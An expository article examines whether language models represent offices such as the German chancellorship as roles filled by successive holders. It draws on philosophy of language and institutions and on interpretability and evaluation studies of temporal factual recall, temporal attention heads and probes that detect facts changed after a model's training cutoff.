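The logician Richard Montague's solution was that the two premises are about different things. "The chancellor is Olaf Scholz" is about the person who holds the office at that moment. Because a change involves at least two moments, "The chancellor will change" is about the function that assigns a chancellor to each time. Leibniz's law does not apply, because the thing that will change is not the thing that is identical to Scholz.

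Montague took the distinction from Rudolf Carnap, whose *Meaning and Necessity* separates the extension of an expression from its intension. The extension of "the chancellor" is the individual it refers to, and its intension is what Carnap calls an individual concept. Montague turned such concepts into functions and, as Partee recounts, eventually had them take times as well as possible worlds as inputs. H(office, *t*), with the office held constant, is an individual concept restricted to the actual world.

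An individual concept seems to be what a role representation needs, but a mathematical function is only a list of inputs and outputs. For the years that have actually happened, a complete individual concept contains the same information as a complete dated table. Unlike a table of actual holders, it also covers possible worlds, such as one where the 2021 election went differently and Armin Laschet might have become chancellor. Duží and Číhalová treat an office as yielding at most one person at a given time, so the function has no value when the office is vacant. The chancellorship was vacant on 10 May 1974, so no name would have been the right answer to "Who is the chancellor?" that day.

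Löbner reports that most later work on formal semantics dropped Montague's treatment, which was complicated for what seemed a marginal phenomenon. Montague wanted one rule for combining any verb with its subject. A few verbs apply to the function, so he had to supply functions to every verb, including "sleep", and then add a postulate that only the current value matters for "sleep".

Few sentences about the chancellor become false when a writer replaces the title with the holder's name, and this may matter for language models. If the chancellor flew to Paris while Scholz held the office, then Scholz flew to Paris. A model could predict most such sentences well without separating the office from the person. Separating them would help it predict the exceptions, such as "the chancellor changes after the election".

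### Names and titles

Names refer differently from titles. In *Naming and Necessity*, Kripke calls an expression a rigid designator if it designates the same object in every possible world where that object exists. "Nixon" is rigid because nobody other than Nixon could have been Nixon, but "the President of the U.S. in 1970" is not, because Hubert Humphrey might have been president that year.

Outdated answers involve change over time, so the relevant concept is temporal rigidity rather than Kripke's definition, which concerns what might have happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rigid Designators* defines temporal rigidity as designating the same individual with respect to other times. "Olaf Scholz" refers to the same man in 2015, 2023 and 2026, while "the chancellor" refers to Merkel, Scholz and Merz in turn. A model with a fixed pair in effect treats "the chancellor" as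 a second name for Scholz.

Adding a date to a title fixes who it refers to. "The chancellor in March 2015" refers to Merkel whether we say it today or in fifty years, although someone else could have held the office then. Duží and Číhalová draw on a related distinction by the logician Arthur Prior between a weak "the", as in "the President of the United States", and a strong "the", as in "the first President of the Czech Republic", which always refers to the same person. The answer to a question that specifies a year therefore never changes, and a model can give it from a dated table without representing succession.

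Models can also keep associating a person with a title they no longer hold. *Entity-Based Evaluation of Political Bias in Automatic Summarization* (2023) tested how models' summaries of news articles changed when one politician's name replaced another's in the articles. Replacing Joe Biden's name significantly reduced how often "Vice President" appeared in the summaries. Most of the models still associated Biden with that title when they summarised articles from 2021, the year he became president.

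Because the rest of each article stayed the same, the difference must have come from what the models associated with the name. This is good evidence of a strong link between a person and an old title. It does not show that this was the only link, because undated pairs would also allow a weaker one between Biden and "President".

### Offices and their powers

John Searle's theory of institutions concentrates on what an office holder may do, which neither a function of time nor a list of names includes. In *Social Ontology*, Searle (2006) imagines a community that builds a wall around its dwellings. The wall decays until only a line of stones remains, but people go on treating the line as a boundary they must not cross. The wall kept people out because of its physical structure, while the stones do so only because people accept that they have a certain status.

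Searle calls this a status function, which usually takes the form "X counts as Y in context C". A piece of paper counts as a twenty-dollar bill in the United States, and George W. Bush counted as its president at the time of Searle's article. The status carries rights and duties, which Searle calls deontic powers. In *Human Social Reality and Language*, his examples for the US president are the power to veto legislation and the obligation to deliver a State of the Union message every year.

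These powers belong to the Y in the formula. When the US presidency passes from one person to another, X changes and the veto stays with Y. A model that has learned this can infer, without separate news reports, that the new president can veto bills and the old one no longer can. The holder's birthplace and children belong to X, so they should not transfer to the new president.

In *Social Ontology*, Searle accepts the philosopher Barry Smith's point that some statuses have no physical object underneath them. A corporation has officers and a mailing address, but no building or person counts as the corporation. Similarly, a vacant chancellorship seems to leave Searle's formula without an X, but the status continues even though nobody counts as chancellor.

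*Restructuring Searle's Making the Social World* includes the criticism that Searle overestimates the role of language in institutions, and that a rule of the form "X counts as Y" leaves the deontic powers implicit. If that is right, a model could learn the sentence "Merz counts as chancellor" without learning what he is allowed to do as chancellor. This is a reason to test knowledge of an office's powers separately from knowledge of who holds it.

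### The finance director

Suppose a company uses an AI assistant to pay its bills. In January a manager tells it to get approval from the finance director before paying any invoice above €10,000. The finance director is Anna Weber. On 1 March Jonas Keller replaces her, and Weber moves to sales. An invoice for €40,000 arrives on 10 March.

If the instruction is about the office, which philosophers call the *de dicto* reading, the assistant needs approval from whoever is finance director when it asks, which means Keller. If the instruction is about the person, the *de re* reading, the assistant needs approval from the woman the manager had in mind in January. Duží and Číhalová connect these readings with Keith Donnellan's distinction between using a description attributively, for whoever fits it, and referentially, for a particular individual.

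They also show that adding dates quickly multiplies such readings. "The US President met with the Czech President in 1994" has at least five, depending partly on whether each title refers to the president in 1994 or the current one. In the company example, the choice is between H(finance directorship, January) and H(finance directorship, 10 March).

The office reading is almost certainly right here, because the rule exists to have a responsible person check large payments, and Weber no longer has that responsibility. But the person reading is sometimes correct. If the manager had written "Ask the finance director what she agreed with this supplier last autumn", the assistant should find Weber in the sales department, because Keller was not there at the time of the agreement.

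The assistant's actions depend on more than which name it retrieves. If nobody has told it about Keller, it will write to Weber under any of the four representations. Like the professor's mistake, this shows only that the assistant lacks the news. Its behavior is more informative after the company announces Keller's appointment. With a dated table, the assistant can then answer "Keller" when someone asks who the finance director is. But it may still accept Weber's signature on 10 March if it has separately learned, from two years of emails, that Weber approves invoices, because the table doesn't connect the director's name with the power to approve them.

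An assistant that represents the finance director as a role would treat the power to approve as moving to Keller on 1 March. It would still treat an approval that Weber gave on 25 February for an earlier invoice as valid, since she held the office when she gave it. If Keller could not start until 15 March, the assistant would wait or ask who was standing in, rather than treat Weber as finance director in the meantime.

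### Tests that could tell the representations apart

Several simple tests could tell these possibilities apart, but each has a weakness. One is to name a year in the prompt, which should show whether the model stores a dated table of office holders or a fixed pair of office and name. But a model that stores no tenures can still pass. Texts about the German chancellor that mention 2015 usually name Merkel, so "2015" in the prompt makes the model more likely to answer "Merkel". Such a model is less likely to pass when the test uses dates just before and after a handover, or offices that few texts mention.

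If a test announces a successor, the model can copy the new name from the prompt. The researcher should therefore also ask about something the announcement leaves out, such as who held the office two years earlier or what the old holder may still do. If the researcher reverses the question, from "Who is chancellor?" to "What office does Scholz hold?", a failure does not necessarily mean that the model's link between person and office lacks a date, because the model may have learned that link in one direction only.

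Invented offices and names prevent a model from relying on memorised facts about a real handover. However, they test how the model handles an office described in its prompt, and it may handle a real office it learned about in training differently. A model could also pass every test by using a dated table of office holders and many separately learned habits about powers and resignations. Experiments on a model's activations are therefore a useful supplement to its answers.

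The table gives the predictions for a model with a mid-2024 cutoff. The prompts for the successor, reversed-question and powers tests include the fact that Merz succeeded Scholz on 6 May 2025.

| Test | One fixed pair | Undated pairs of different strength | Dated table | Role representation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a year: "Who was chancellor in 2015?" | Scholz, as for any other year | Whichever name has the most support; "2015" helps Merkel | Merkel | Merkel |
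| Announcing a successor: "Who is chancellor now, and who was in 2023?" | The same name for both | Often the same name for both, since mentioning Merz supports him for either year | Merz now, Scholz in 2023 | Merz now, Scholz in 2023; Scholz is now a former chancellor |
| A vacancy: "Scholz has left and nobody has replaced him. Who is chancellor?" | Scholz | Scholz or Merkel | No name, or Scholz carried forward from the last row | Nobody at present; a successor should follow |
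| Reversing the question: "What office does Scholz hold?" | Chancellor, if the link works in both directions | The title with the strongest link to his name | Chancellor only for the years of his tenure, if the model can search by person | He is no longer chancellor |
| Asking about powers: "Who can propose new ministers now?" | Scholz, if the model links the power to his name | The name that appears most often with that power | No prediction, because the table contains no powers | Merz, and no longer Scholz |

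## How models answer when the question names a year

If a model names Merkel as German chancellor for 2015 and Scholz for 2023, it cannot have stored only a single fixed pair of office and name, because that would give the same answer for both years. But a dated table, a role representation or several undated pairs could each produce those answers.

Questions about the years around a handover reveal more about how a model matches office holders to years. Lee Myung-bak won South Korea's presidential election in December 2007 and took office in February 2008. Many texts therefore link 2007 with Lee, although Roh Moo-hyun was president for the whole of that year. A model with a complete dated table would name Roh for 2007 as reliably as for 2005, while a model that relies on which names and years occur together would be more likely to name Lee.

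### How often models get the year right

Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *ChroKnowledge*, tested whether models give the right answer for every year of a period. They took 8,330 facts from Wikidata that changed between 2010 and 2023, and 8,302 that could have changed but didn't. The facts include the positions people hold and the teams athletes play for. For each year, the model saw four solved examples and then completed a line such as "In 2020, Donald Tusk, position held". The researchers did this with five sets of examples and counted a year as correct only if all five answers were right.

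They call a fact "Known" if the model is correct in every year, and "Partial Known" if it is correct in some years but not others. On a sample of a tenth of the facts, five of the models had these shares of "Known" facts:

| Model | Facts that changed | Facts that stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 24.2% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 21.0% | 28.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.5% | 25.4% |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 12.9% | 21.6% |
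| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9.1% | 17.6% |

Mixing up years explains only part of why the shares in the first column are low. The models also failed on most facts that stayed the same, where one answer is right for every year. Many of the facts are obscure, such as who runs Spain's national library. The gap between the columns is about eight percentage points for all five models, and part of it may come from differences between the two sets of facts.

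The answer key may also contain errors. Where Wikidata has no entry for a year, the researchers carry the previous answer forward. They illustrate the rule with Cristiano Ronaldo, who played for Manchester United in 2009 and Real Madrid in 2018. With only those two entries, the answer key would list him at Manchester United through 2017, although he moved to Madrid in 2009.

For one of the "Partial Known" facts, a model correctly placed the footballer Nana Akwasi Asare at FC Utrecht in 2010 and 2012, but wrongly placed him at FC Groningen in 2011. Someone who had learned when Asare joined and left Utrecht would not make this mistake. The error suggests that the model links each year to a club separately, or at least does not reliably use the start and end of a tenure.

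The researchers tried to repair such gaps by showing the model the right answers for the surrounding years. On average, this added 2.8 percentage points to the share of "Known" facts from cases where the answer had not changed, but only 0.4 points from cases where it had. A model can get the unchanged cases right by copying the previous year's answer, so the larger gain is little evidence that it used the year in the question.

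Another way to test a model is to keep the answer fixed and vary the year. In *Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, Ammar Khodja, Béchet and colleagues (2025) compared the probability of "Barack Obama" after "In 2011, who was the president of the USA?" and after the same question about 1998. They did this for 2,003 well-known past facts and 18 models with up to 70 billion weights. The five best models gave the answer a higher probability when the question had the right date in 72% to 83% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

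However, even the most reliable model, Gemma 2 with 27 billion weights, won every comparison for only about 6% of the facts. This standard is very strict, because an average fact has 11 right dates and 74 wrong ones, divided among years, months and days, which makes roughly 270 comparisons. A model that won each comparison with an independent probability of 99% would win them all for only 7% of facts.

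The location of the errors is more informative than the 6%, because some are too far from the tenure to be explained by uncertainty about the exact day of a handover. Ammar Khodja and colleagues measured the distance from a wrong date to the middle of the tenure, in multiples of the tenure's length. For Obama's eight years as president, a distance of at least three means 1989 or earlier, or 2037 or later. They then looked at facts for which a model got at least 95% of its comparisons right. Of the wrong years that the model still ranked above a right one, 28% were at a distance of at least one and 9% at a distance of at least three.

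Models also had trouble moving from a year to a date within it. If Obama was president throughout 2011, he was president on 14 March 2011. But when one of the five most reliable models got every comparison right at one level of detail, such as years, it still got at least one wrong at another, such as days, in 38% of cases on average. Explaining in the prompt that years consist of months and days reduced this to 32%. A model that stored tenures as intervals and compared dates with them should rarely make such errors.

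These two tests cover sports teams, marriages and national borders as well as offices. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* tests four models with up to eight billion weights on 8,746 changes of office holder. When the question contained no date, each model gave the older of two consecutive holders the higher probability in 53% to 54% of cases, close to chance. Adding a date from the newer holder's tenure raised the probability of the newer name slightly, by an average of roughly 9% to 20% per token.

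The paper's main result looks much stronger, but it shows how often one dated phrasing works where another already does. The researchers selected cases, between 101 and 596 per model, in which the undated question favoured the old name but "As of [date], who was…?" favoured the new one, showing that the weights contained it. Adding "In [year]:" to the undated question made the new name more likely in 61% to 81% of these cases. An instruction to give the most up-to-date fact worked in only 15% to 42%, so a specific year does help more than a general request.

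The researchers compared only the probabilities of the two names. When the models could write freely, they often continued with a definition or other text instead of a name, and no method consistently got them to name the newer holder.

### Attention heads that respond to the year

Some researchers have looked for the parts of a model that use the year. In *Does Time Have Its Place?*, Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025) treat a model as a network of attention heads and MLPs joined by connections. They score each connection by how much the right name depends on it:

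score = log *p*(name, with the connection) − log *p*(name, without it)

They estimated these scores with a gradient-based method and kept the connections that scored above 0.1. These connections form a circuit, a small part of the network that should reproduce the model's behaviour on that question. They built circuits for facts that change, such as the presidents of Argentina and South Korea in 1999, 2004 and 2009, and for timeless facts, such as the number of sides of a triangle. Then they looked for heads that appeared in almost all of the dated circuits but in none of the timeless ones, and found two such "temporal heads" in Llama 2, in layers 15 and 18. The circuits only roughly reproduce the full model's behaviour. Those for changing facts in Llama 2 scored an average of 55 out of 100 on this measure.

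To test the heads directly, the researchers set their output to zero and repeated the questions. One prompt was "In XXXX, the president of South Korea was", with a year between 1999 and 2009. The score is the share of probability that the right president receives when the model has to divide it among the presidents of that period. The table gives the average scores before and after the researchers switched off the heads:

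| Model | All changing facts | Presidents | Timeless facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7B) | 29.7% → 25.6% | 80.7% → 75.6% | 61.8% → 61.7% |
| Qwen1.5 (7B) | 22.4% → 19.8% | 57.2% → 49.4% | 62.7% → 62.6% |
| Phi-3-mini | 35.4% → 26.0% | 72.1% → 69.6% | 59.8% → 60.6% |

Results on timeless facts barely changed, so the heads seem to matter mainly for dated questions. But the effect on questions about office holders is modest. Without its two temporal heads, Llama 2 still gave three quarters of the probability to the right president. Phi-3-mini's large overall drop comes almost entirely from questions about defence budgets, where its score fell from 73.7% to 11.5%. Without that category, its average would have fallen only from 29.1% to 28.4%.

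In the South Korean example, the probability of wrong names also spiked around handovers, as one would expect, between 2002 and 2003 and between 2007 and 2008. Some uncertainty about 2003 and 2008 is reasonable because each year had two presidents. But only one person held the office in 2002 and in 2007, and the successor won an election in December of each year. The spikes may therefore come from text that links the election year with the winner, which would be evidence that models learn associations between names and years rather than a table of tenures.

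The heads also appeared, more weakly, when the prompt described the year in words, replacing "In 2004" with "In the year the Summer Olympics were held in Athens". Park and colleagues could also use the heads to correct a wrong answer. They recorded a head's output on prompts for which the model gave the right name for a year, then added it to the computation for a prompt on which the model had failed. In their example, this changed the answer from Vladimir Putin to Dmitry Medvedev. Of all the heads they tried, the one in layer 18 succeeded most often.

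Some models probably lack temporal heads. *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall* (2026) repeated the search on three newer, smaller models and found three such heads in Gemma 2 2B but none in Qwen3-4B or Llama 3.2 1B. Models may differ in where they process the year, or some may process it across too many heads for this method to detect.

### Two routes from the year to the answer

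Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026) give a more complete account in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*. They traced how four models with seven or eight billion weights process the year, using TempLAMA, a set of dated questions about 2010 to 2020. Every prompt gives the year, then the subject, then the relation. An example could be "In 2015, Olaf Scholz held the position of". The answer is First Mayor of Hamburg for 2015 and finance minister for 2019.

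A token in these models can receive information only from earlier tokens. In this prompt, information about "2015" can therefore reach the tokens of Scholz's name, the words "held the position", and the final word "of", from which the model predicts the answer. The researchers blocked each path in turn, over nine neighbouring layers at a time. Blocking the path to the name in the early and middle layers reduced the probability of the right answer, as did blocking the path to the final word from the middle layers onward. Blocking the path to the words in between had little effect.

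So the year affects the answer in two main ways. It can change the model's representation of the person, which then affects the final word, or it can affect the final word directly.

Niwa and colleagues used activation patching to examine the route through the person. In the Scholz example, they would copy the residual stream at the last token of his name from the 2015 prompt into the 2019 prompt. In all four models, patching made the answer for the copied year more likely and the answer for the prompt's own year less likely, while the probabilities of the person's other positions or teams changed little on average. By the middle layers, the representation of the name therefore contains information about what was true of that person in the year the prompt names.

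A simpler explanation is that "2015" adds the same signal to every name, and later layers combine this general mark of the year with what they store about the person. To test this, the researchers averaged the difference in state between two years over many other subjects and added that average to the subject's state. They also blocked every other path from the year. The subject's true state for the year recovered between 24% and 38% of the difference between the two answers, depending on the model. The average shift recovered at most 10%, and nothing in one model. A general mark of the year therefore explains at most about a quarter of the effect, and most of the effect is specific to the combination of person and year.

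This result counts against the simplest version of undated pairs, in which a year favors the same names whatever the question is about. It fits a dated table well, since a table has a separate entry for each combination. But a model with a role representation would also need different information about different people in the same year, so the result does not distinguish a dated table from a role representation.

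The relation determines what the model extracts at the final word from the representation of the person, such as Scholz's office rather than his party or employer. Different attention heads become active for different relations. Removing what the most relation-sensitive tenth of the heads carried from the name to the final word changed the model's top answer in 52% to 67% of cases, compared with only 2% to 5% for the heads most sensitive to the year. If the representation of the name already reflects the year, the same heads can read it out for any year. This may be one reason why switching off one or two temporal heads did so little damage to the answers about presidents.

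On the direct route, attention carries the year to the final word, where the MLPs turn it into a preference for an answer. When the researchers transferred only this year signal from a run with one year to a run with the other, it recovered 37% to 49% of the difference between the two answers. When they also held the MLP outputs fixed, it recovered no more than 1%. The preference appeared in the upper layers.

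*Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* reports a related result for questions about offices. Copying the final token's state from a dated question into an undated one, at a single upper layer, switched the preference from the old holder to the new one in 72% to 85% of conflict cases. The method itself partly produces this effect, so the result does not precisely locate where the name is determined. In Llama-3.1-8B, the effect was strongest in the last layer, where the final token's state already determines the next word, so copying that state is close to copying the answer.

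### How the two routes combine

The routes could back each other up, with one taking over when the other fails, or they could each contribute a share. Niwa and colleagues measured the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the right answer for another year, and recorded how much access to the year increased this margin. They allowed the year to reach only the person's name, only the final word, both, or neither. If each route contributes a share, then

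gain(name only) + gain(final word only) = gain(both)

The separate gains from the two routes added up to within 5% of their joint gain in three models and 7% below it in the fourth. In a separate test, weakening the route through the person did not strengthen the direct route. Together, the two routes accounted for 69% to 90% of the year's full effect. The remainder depends on other tokens that receive information about the year.

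The balance depends on the kind of fact. Positions rely more on the representation of the person, and sports teams more on the direct route:

| Measure, range over the four models | Position held | Sports team |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the two routes' gain that comes through the person | 64–75% | 20–46% |
| Effect of patching the person's representation on the right answer, as a share of the difference between the two years | 59–77% | 29–50% |
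| Recovery through the MLPs on the direct route | 16–23% | 43–68% |

The three measures come from different interventions and agree, so the contrast is unlikely to be an accident of one method. Niwa and colleagues do not establish why the balance differs. For office holders, the balance means that the important step usually takes place early, when the model combines the year with the name.

### What this implies about roles

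The selection of questions is one reason to be cautious about concluding that these models represent an office as something that different people fill over time. Niwa and colleagues kept a subject only if its answer changed over the years and the model was right for at least two years with different answers. This suits a study of how a correct answer arises, since there is nothing to trace where the model has no dated knowledge. As a result, the study shows that these models can select an answer by year, but not how commonly they do. Smaller models answered too few questions correctly to be included.

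A more serious problem is the direction of the questions. In "In 2015, Olaf Scholz held the position of", the person is the subject and the office is the answer. The function behind this question is

position(person, *t*) = office

whereas H(office, *t*) gives a person. The experiment follows one man through a series of jobs. A role representation requires the reverse, one job that passes through a series of people. A model could store a dated list of positions for Merkel and another for Scholz, both containing the words "Chancellor of Germany", without representing that Scholz took over the very office that Merkel left. *ChroKnowledge* has the same limitation, because its questions about positions also start from the person. Nor can one assume that a model that answers in one direction can answer in the other.

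In the tests of temporal heads and *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, the prompt names the office and the model supplies the holder. The results show that the year can change which holder a model rates as most likely, but a model that had only stored a list of holders and their dates could do the same.

Word order also matters. The route through the subject works only if the year comes first, since the subject's tokens cannot receive information from later words. People often put the year at the end, as in "Who was chancellor in 2015?" The tokens of "chancellor" then cannot reflect the year, and the model has to combine the two later. Niwa and colleagues did not test this order because it would have required unusual English sentences or a different construction.

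Questions about order that don't name a year would come closer to testing whether models represent offices as roles. *Evaluating List Construction and Temporal Understanding capabilities of Large Language Models* (2025) includes one that asked which positions the Canadian politician Rob Nicholson held after serving as minister of national defence. The model listed positions he had held before then. Other answers omitted positions or gave the wrong start or end dates. These are individual examples rather than error rates, and they again concern a person's career, but they show that a model can recall several correct positions and still get their order wrong.

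A model may do better if it lists the office holders in order before answering. In *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering* (2025), prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning about time led models to produce timelines, such as a list of presidential terms. The model can then find the year in its own text. This could correct errors in selecting a name, as long as the timeline is right. It also makes a correct answer harder to interpret, because the model may have put the timeline together only while answering.

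All of these results come from models well behind the best of late 2026. The models whose answers were tested include Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o mini, both from 2024, and the largest models whose internal workings were studied have about eight billion parameters. Current models probably make fewer mistakes about years, but better answers alone would not show whether they represent offices as roles, because memorizing a more complete list of who held each office and when would improve the answers just as much.

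A useful next step would be to repeat the two-route experiment with offices as subjects. *Temporal Alignment of Time Sensitive Facts with Activation Engineering* (2025) describes a dataset with suitable questions. It covers heads of government in more than 175 countries from 1945 to 2020 and has up to 13,125 questions that name a year. Researchers could copy the representation of "the German chancellor" from a 2015 prompt into a 2023 prompt and check whether the answers about the chancellor's name, predecessor and party all change to those for 2015. If they did, the representation would contain more than an entry in a list of names. If only the name changed, a table of names by date would remain the simpler explanation.

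## Whether models carry an internal sign that a holder has changed

Elbadry and colleagues report that the activations of a model with a training cutoff in September 2022 differ between questions whose answer changed after the cutoff and questions whose answer did not. If so, the model would store more about an office than its holder's name, and software could use the difference to decide when to search. The result needs explaining, because the model cannot have learned about changes after its cutoff, such as Friedrich Merz becoming German chancellor in May 2025.

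### The questions and the five kinds of answer

The researchers built 3,511 questions about 1,342 facts from a copy of Wikidata dated 27 April 2026. Each question names a year between 2010 and 2026 and asks who heads a government, coaches a team, chairs an organisation or owns something, such as a company. Ownership, though not an office, also passes from one holder to the next.

Six instruction-tuned models with two to nine billion weights answered every question. The researchers sorted the answers by whom the model named and by whether the correct holder took office after the model's cutoff. If so, the question is called "changed" here, and otherwise "unchanged". For Llama 2, whose cutoff is September 2022, a question about the German chancellor in 2024 is unchanged because Olaf Scholz was already in office at the cutoff, while the same question about 2026 is changed.

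| Category in the paper | Question | Whom the model named | Answers, all six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable-correct | Unchanged | The right holder | 2,615 |
| Anachronism | Unchanged | A wrong holder who had left before the cutoff | 1,903 |
| Stale recall | Changed | An earlier holder | 454 |
| Obsolete-current | Changed | The cutoff holder | 396 |
| Confabulation | Changed | Nobody on the list of holders | 2,139 |

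Elbadry and colleagues' sorting rule limits "stale recall" to people who held the office before the person in office at the training cutoff. Their description of the term, recalling someone who was correct during training, sounds as if it means the person in office at the cutoff.

When these models gave an outdated name for a changed question, they named an earlier holder slightly more often than the cutoff holder. In 72% of the wrong answers in the table's last three rows, they named nobody who had ever held the position. Many of the facts are obscure, and the models also got only about 15% of the unchanged questions right. Most of their mistakes on the unchanged questions fall into another category that the researchers do not analyse separately.

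### A probe for changes after the cutoff

For each model, the researchers trained a linear probe to predict from the residual stream whether a question was changed. They used the activations at the first meaningful token of the model's answer, tried every layer and reported the best layer's result.

They measured success by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It has a simple meaning. Pick one changed and one unchanged question at random:

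AUROC = P(the changed question gets the higher score)

Guessing gives 0.5, and a probe that ranks every changed question above every unchanged one gets 1.

The year in the question can inflate this number. A question about 2015 can never be changed, because whoever held the office in 2015 took office before any of the six cutoffs. A probe that only detected "2026" in the prompt would therefore do well. To limit this effect, the researchers also trained and tested probes only on questions about years after each model's cutoff:

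| Model | Training cutoff | AUROC, all years | AUROC, years after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7B) | September 2022 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Mistral (7B) | September 2023 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | December 2023 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | June 2024 | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | June 2024 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| Gemma 2 (2B) | June 2024 | 0.94 | 0.84 |

Elbadry and colleagues consider the problem solved by this restriction, but the year probably still has some influence. More offices have changed hands by 2026 than by 2024, so even among years after the cutoff, a later year makes a change more likely. Llama 2, which has the most years after its cutoff, scores highest, and the three models with the fewest score lowest. This could also be because fewer years leave fewer training examples. Testing the probe only on questions about 2026 would separate the two explanations.

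### Why confidence is a poor guide

A simpler way to catch outdated names would be to distrust answers that the model itself is unsure of. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens:

entropy = −Σ *p* × ln *p*

The sentence-counting predictor gave a long-serving predecessor 94% and the successor 6%. The entropy of this distribution is 0.23, compared with 0.69 for an even split, so it is low even though the most probable name is out of date.

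Elbadry and colleagues tried eleven existing methods on the changed and unchanged questions. Some use entropy or the probability of the answer, some compare repeated answers to the same question, and others use probes for truth or uncertainty. Their average AUROC ranged from 0.49 to 0.57, against 0.89 for the new probe. Part of that gap arises because the existing methods were not trained on labels marking which questions were changed. When the researchers retrained one of the existing classifiers on those labels, its average rose from 0.53 to 0.82.

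An alarm set at the 80th percentile of entropy missed an average of 55% of the answers that named an earlier holder, with a range of 37% to 72% across models. About 31% of these answers had higher confidence than the median correct answer.

These last figures are more encouraging than the AUROCs. If confidence contained no information about whether an answer was correct or outdated, 50% of the outdated answers would be more confident than the median correct one, but only 31% were. Average entropy was 1.12 for correct answers, 1.99 for answers naming earlier holders and 2.93 for confabulations. The AUROCs are probably near chance because they compare changed with unchanged questions, and the models got most of the unchanged ones wrong as well. Confidence is therefore of some use for detecting wrong answers, but of almost none for detecting that an office has changed hands since the cutoff.

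The researchers also checked whether their probe was an uncertainty or correctness probe in disguise. A linear probe's weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the cosine of the angle between two directions is 0 when they are perpendicular. The cosines between the new probe and the other two were at most 0.14 in size. They then removed the uncertainty and correctness directions from the activations. For a single direction *u* of length 1, that means replacing the activation *h* with

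*h* − (*h* · *u*) *u*

After this step, the AUROC of a retrained probe for changed questions rose or fell by at most 0.001, so the probe does not depend on those two directions. But the result is only weak evidence of what it does depend on. Llama 2's residual stream has 4,096 numbers per token, and in a space that large, two random directions are nearly perpendicular, so a direction for the year or the type of office would pass the same tests.

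### What a model could know about a later change

A probe's score depends only on the prompt, the model's weights and the probe's weights. If Merz had lost the February 2025 election, Llama 2 would have produced the same activations for a question about the chancellor in 2026. The probe can therefore detect at most something that makes a change likely, not whether a particular change happened. It learns to do this from labels that the researchers took from Wikidata in 2026.

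A control rules out the possibility that the probe responds whenever a model names someone from the past. If it did, it should also give high scores to "anachronisms", where the model also names a holder who left before the cutoff. These answers had negative average scores in all six models, while answers naming an earlier holder to a changed question had positive ones. In Llama 2, the averages were −5.7 for anachronisms and +4.1 for earlier holders named in answer to changed questions.

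### How often an office changes hands

A model might represent some facts as more likely to change than others. In *MuLan*, Fierro, Garneau and colleagues (2024) compared changeable facts, such as a country's head of government, with permanent ones, such as a person's place of birth. They trained linear probes on some relations and tested them on others. The probes separated changeable from permanent facts with 74% to 89% accuracy, while a classifier that counted words in the question templates reached 60% to 64%. The activations thus contained information about changeability that carried over to new kinds of facts.

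Word counting is a weak comparison, however, because it treats "manager" and "coach" as unrelated words. Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?*, trained a better text classifier on real users' questions in seven languages. Without looking inside the model that would answer, it reached an F1 score, which balances false alarms against missed cases, of 0.91. GPT-4.1 reached 0.81 when asked directly whether an answer would change, and random guessing scored 0.64. A model's uncertainty was again a weak signal, with correlations of only 0.17 to 0.35 with whether the answer could change.

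The four relations in Elbadry and colleagues' test are all changeable, so telling changeable from permanent facts would not be enough. But coaches come and go much faster than company owners. Suppose a test has 100 questions about coaches, of which 80 are changed, and 100 about owners, of which 10 are changed. A classifier that gives every coach the same high score and every owner the same low one, with ties counting half, gets

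AUROC = (80 × 90 + ½ × 80 × 20 + ½ × 10 × 90) / (90 × 110) ≈ 0.85

That is as good as the probe's result for Qwen 2.5, although the classifier is given only the type of position. Testing on unseen facts does not prevent a probe from relying on the type of position, since it can learn from one set of coaches that coaches in general change often.

The most important control missing from the paper is a classifier that sees only the text of the question. Damirchi, Imezadelajara and colleagues warn more generally in *Truth as a Trajectory* that linear probes can learn surface patterns in the wording. If a text classifier matched the probe, there would be no reason to think the probe had found anything about the model's knowledge.

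The evidence is less clear on whether models also behave differently with changeable facts. Fierro and colleagues found lower confidence on these facts. Llama 2 gave the first token of its answer an average probability of 0.28, compared with 0.55 for permanent facts with one answer. They also found that most models more readily accepted a made-up replacement in the prompt when the fact was changeable. But *DYNAMICQA* (Marjanović, Yu and colleagues, 2024) found that text in the prompt shifted answers about changeable facts less.

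*Temporal Conflicts in LLMs* (Dey, Ounis and colleagues, 2026) reproduced both studies' results, each on its own data. The lower confidence did not appear on DYNAMICQA's data, and the easier updating held there for only one of four models, by a tiny margin. One reason may be that DYNAMICQA counts a fact as changeable if people have edited its Wikidata entry more than once, which includes corrections to facts that never changed. On MuLan's data, changeable facts were clearly easier to update than permanent ones with a single answer in the four-billion-weight version of Gemma 3, but not in the smaller or larger version. MuLan's probe is therefore better evidence of a difference than these behavioural results, although Dey and colleagues did not repeat the probe experiment.

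### The same question to models with different cutoffs

Elbadry and colleagues' strongest evidence that the probe's scores depend on more than the question comes from an experiment with pairs of models. They took facts that changed between two models' training cutoffs, gave both models the same prompt and compared the scores from each model's own probe. For example, Rishi Sunak became British prime minister in October 2022, a month after Llama 2's cutoff and more than a year before Llama 3.1's. The identity of the prime minister in 2023 is therefore a changed fact for Llama 2 but an unchanged one for Llama 3.1.

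In each of the twelve pairs, the model with the earlier cutoff had the higher score with a probability between 0.975 and 0.998. For Mistral and Llama 3.1, whose cutoffs are only three months apart, the probability was 0.992 on 128 questions. Since the prompts were identical, the researchers conclude that the difference must come from what each model knows.

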